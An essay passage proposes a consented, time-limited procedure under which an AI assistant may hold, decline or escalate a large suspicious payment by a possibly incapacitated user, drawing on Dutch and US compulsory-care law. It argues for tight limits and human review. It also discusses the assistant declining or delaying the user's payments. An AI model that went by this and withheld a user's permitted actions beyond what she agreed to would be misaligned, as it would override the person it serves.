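Suppose that two years ago the user agreed to let her assistant hold any payment of more than $5,000 to a new recipient for 24 hours, or for up to four business days if an outside assessor takes the case. She named her sister as her contact and signed a springing power of attorney that lets her sister block a payment if an independent clinician finds that the user can't make that decision. Her own lawyer checked that she understood both documents and that nobody had pressured her to sign.

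| Step | Who acts | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question and warn the user | Assistant | The payment waits for her reply |
| Pause the payment | Assistant, as she agreed | The hold ends after 24 hours |
| Alert the named contact | Assistant | The case goes to the assessor anyway |
| Assess this decision | Independent clinician | The hold ends after four business days |
| Grant limited authority | The clinician certifies; the sister receives the authority | Nobody gains any authority |
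| Tell the user | Clinician | The authority doesn't start until someone reaches her |
| Hear a challenge | Second clinician, then a court if necessary | The authority ends after five business days |
| Restore control | Assistant and bank | The authority ends by itself after 30 days |

On Monday at 10 a.m., the user asks the assistant to send the money. The assistant asks her who the man is and what the payment is for, shows her any signs of fraud, and explains that she may not be able to get the money back. If she sends a roofing contract that checks out, the assistant pays the bill. If she says that he may well be a swindler but she wants to take the chance, she has shown she understands the risk. The assistant can still decline, but it has no reason to ask for an assessment. It may have a reason if she instead asks whether her late husband has approved the payment, and then can't say who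 will receive it.

The assistant holds the payment and tells her when the hold will end. A scammer might coach her to turn off the safeguard, so her agreement says that cancelling it takes effect only after a week. This delay is a milder version of the Dutch rule on withdrawing a directive. If she had never agreed to holds, the assistant could only openly decline to make the payment, tell her how else she could pay, and report its suspicion to her bank where the law allows.

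The obvious objection to a sequence of checks like this is that it takes time, and some dangers can't wait. If the user collapses or says she has taken an overdose, the assistant should contact the emergency services at once. It doesn't need to establish that she lacks capacity first, because it is asking for help, not taking over a decision.

The law lets people act faster in emergencies but limits how long their power lasts. Nauta and Meynen explain in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* that a Dutch mayor, rather than a judge, can authorise temporary compulsory care in very urgent cases. Every American state allows an emergency psychiatric hold, typically for 24 to 72 hours, and a further short-term commitment leads to a hearing within five to seven days. An emergency exception for AI assistants could likewise allow only brief, easily reversible steps, with an outsider reviewing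 every use even if nobody complained. It might let the assistant delay a payment for a few hours, but never change the user's passwords or move her savings. Urgency alone shouldn't trigger the exception, because swindlers make almost every payment they request seem urgent.

Next, the assistant tells the user that it will contact her sister, then asks the sister to call the user that day, without mentioning the man or the amount. The assessor later receives the messages about this payment, but not three years of private conversation. *EEFA*, an untested scheme for scoring the conduct of AI agents, includes this sort of data minimisation among its criteria (Pallikala and Hariprasad, 2026). But a short file can leave out evidence in the user's favour, such as a message from last spring about a leaking roof, so she should be able to add to it.

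An assistant shouldn't gain more power because its user is alone, so if a user has no trusted contact, the case goes straight to the independent assessor. Someone still needs to help the user prepare and, if necessary, object. Dutch law entitles people who write a directive to help from a patients' adviser, and Scholten and colleagues suggest that a neutral person, such as a peer support worker, could join the drafting. A charity or local council could offer users a similar adviser. If no adviser or independent assessor is available, the assistant should decline or escalate rather than override the user.

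On Tuesday a clinician who hasn't read the assistant's conclusion visits the user and asks only about this payment. The finding wouldn't cover her groceries, her will or her right to dismiss the assistant. If no clinician can see her by Friday morning, the hold ends, and the assistant must either send the money or tell her that it won't, so that she can go to her bank. Some swindlers will get their money by waiting out the hold. But a hold that lasted until an assessor was free could go on for months, as detentions in England have, and evidence that was enough to delay the payment for a day wouldn't justify delaying it for four weeks.

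Even an independent check can become a formality if the assessor confirms every case, which adds delay without protecting the user. The Dutch law was partly meant to reduce compulsory care, but according to Nauta and Meynen this hasn't happened yet. Two critics they quote complain that the law requires so many letters that it frustrates patients and professionals and leaves them less time together. Adding reviewers can make a check less thorough if each assumes that another has looked carefully. Whoever runs the assessment service could send its clinicians occasional staged cases in which an actor plainly understands the payment, and publish how often they wrongly find incapacity.

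If the clinician finds that the user can't weigh this payment, her sister can keep the $40,000 from going to this man for 30 days. The sister can't spend the money, change the passwords or stop the user from talking to him. The assistant only carries out the sister's decision, because English law prevents software from holding a lasting power of attorney and the same limit would be sensible elsewhere. If the user had never signed a power of attorney, her sister would have to ask a court for this authority, and the assistant could do nothing beyond the agreed hold.

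On the same day, the clinician tells the user, in person and in writing, what the finding covers, when her sister's authority ends and how to object. The user may forget the visit, so the assistant should repeat this information whenever she asks about the payment.

She can object by telling any of them that she disagrees. The assistant must pass the objection on and must not treat it as a symptom. A second clinician has five business days to examine her, a short deadline in case the man is a real roofer. Meanwhile, the money stays in her account and she keeps control of everything else. This is less generous than the 2023 health-care act, but if her objection released the payment, a review couldn't bring the money back, whereas she can still send it if the review supports her. If the second clinician finds that she can decide, or doesn't report in time, her sister's authority ends.

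Even if she doesn't object, or the second clinician agrees with the first, the authority ends after 30 days. It ends sooner if she recovers, for example after antibiotics clear an infection that was making her delirious. Anyone who wants another 30 days has to obtain a new finding, and she doesn't have to prove that she has capacity. Similarly, one purpose of compulsory care under Dutch law is to help the person regain as much autonomy as possible.

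To restore the user's control, the assistant should give her a full record of what everyone did, send the blocked payment if she understands it and still wants to make it, and ask the bank to remove any warning it placed on her account. It also shouldn't count the old finding against her the next time she makes an unusual payment, because delirium that left her unable to weigh a payment in March is only weak evidence that she can't weigh one in June.
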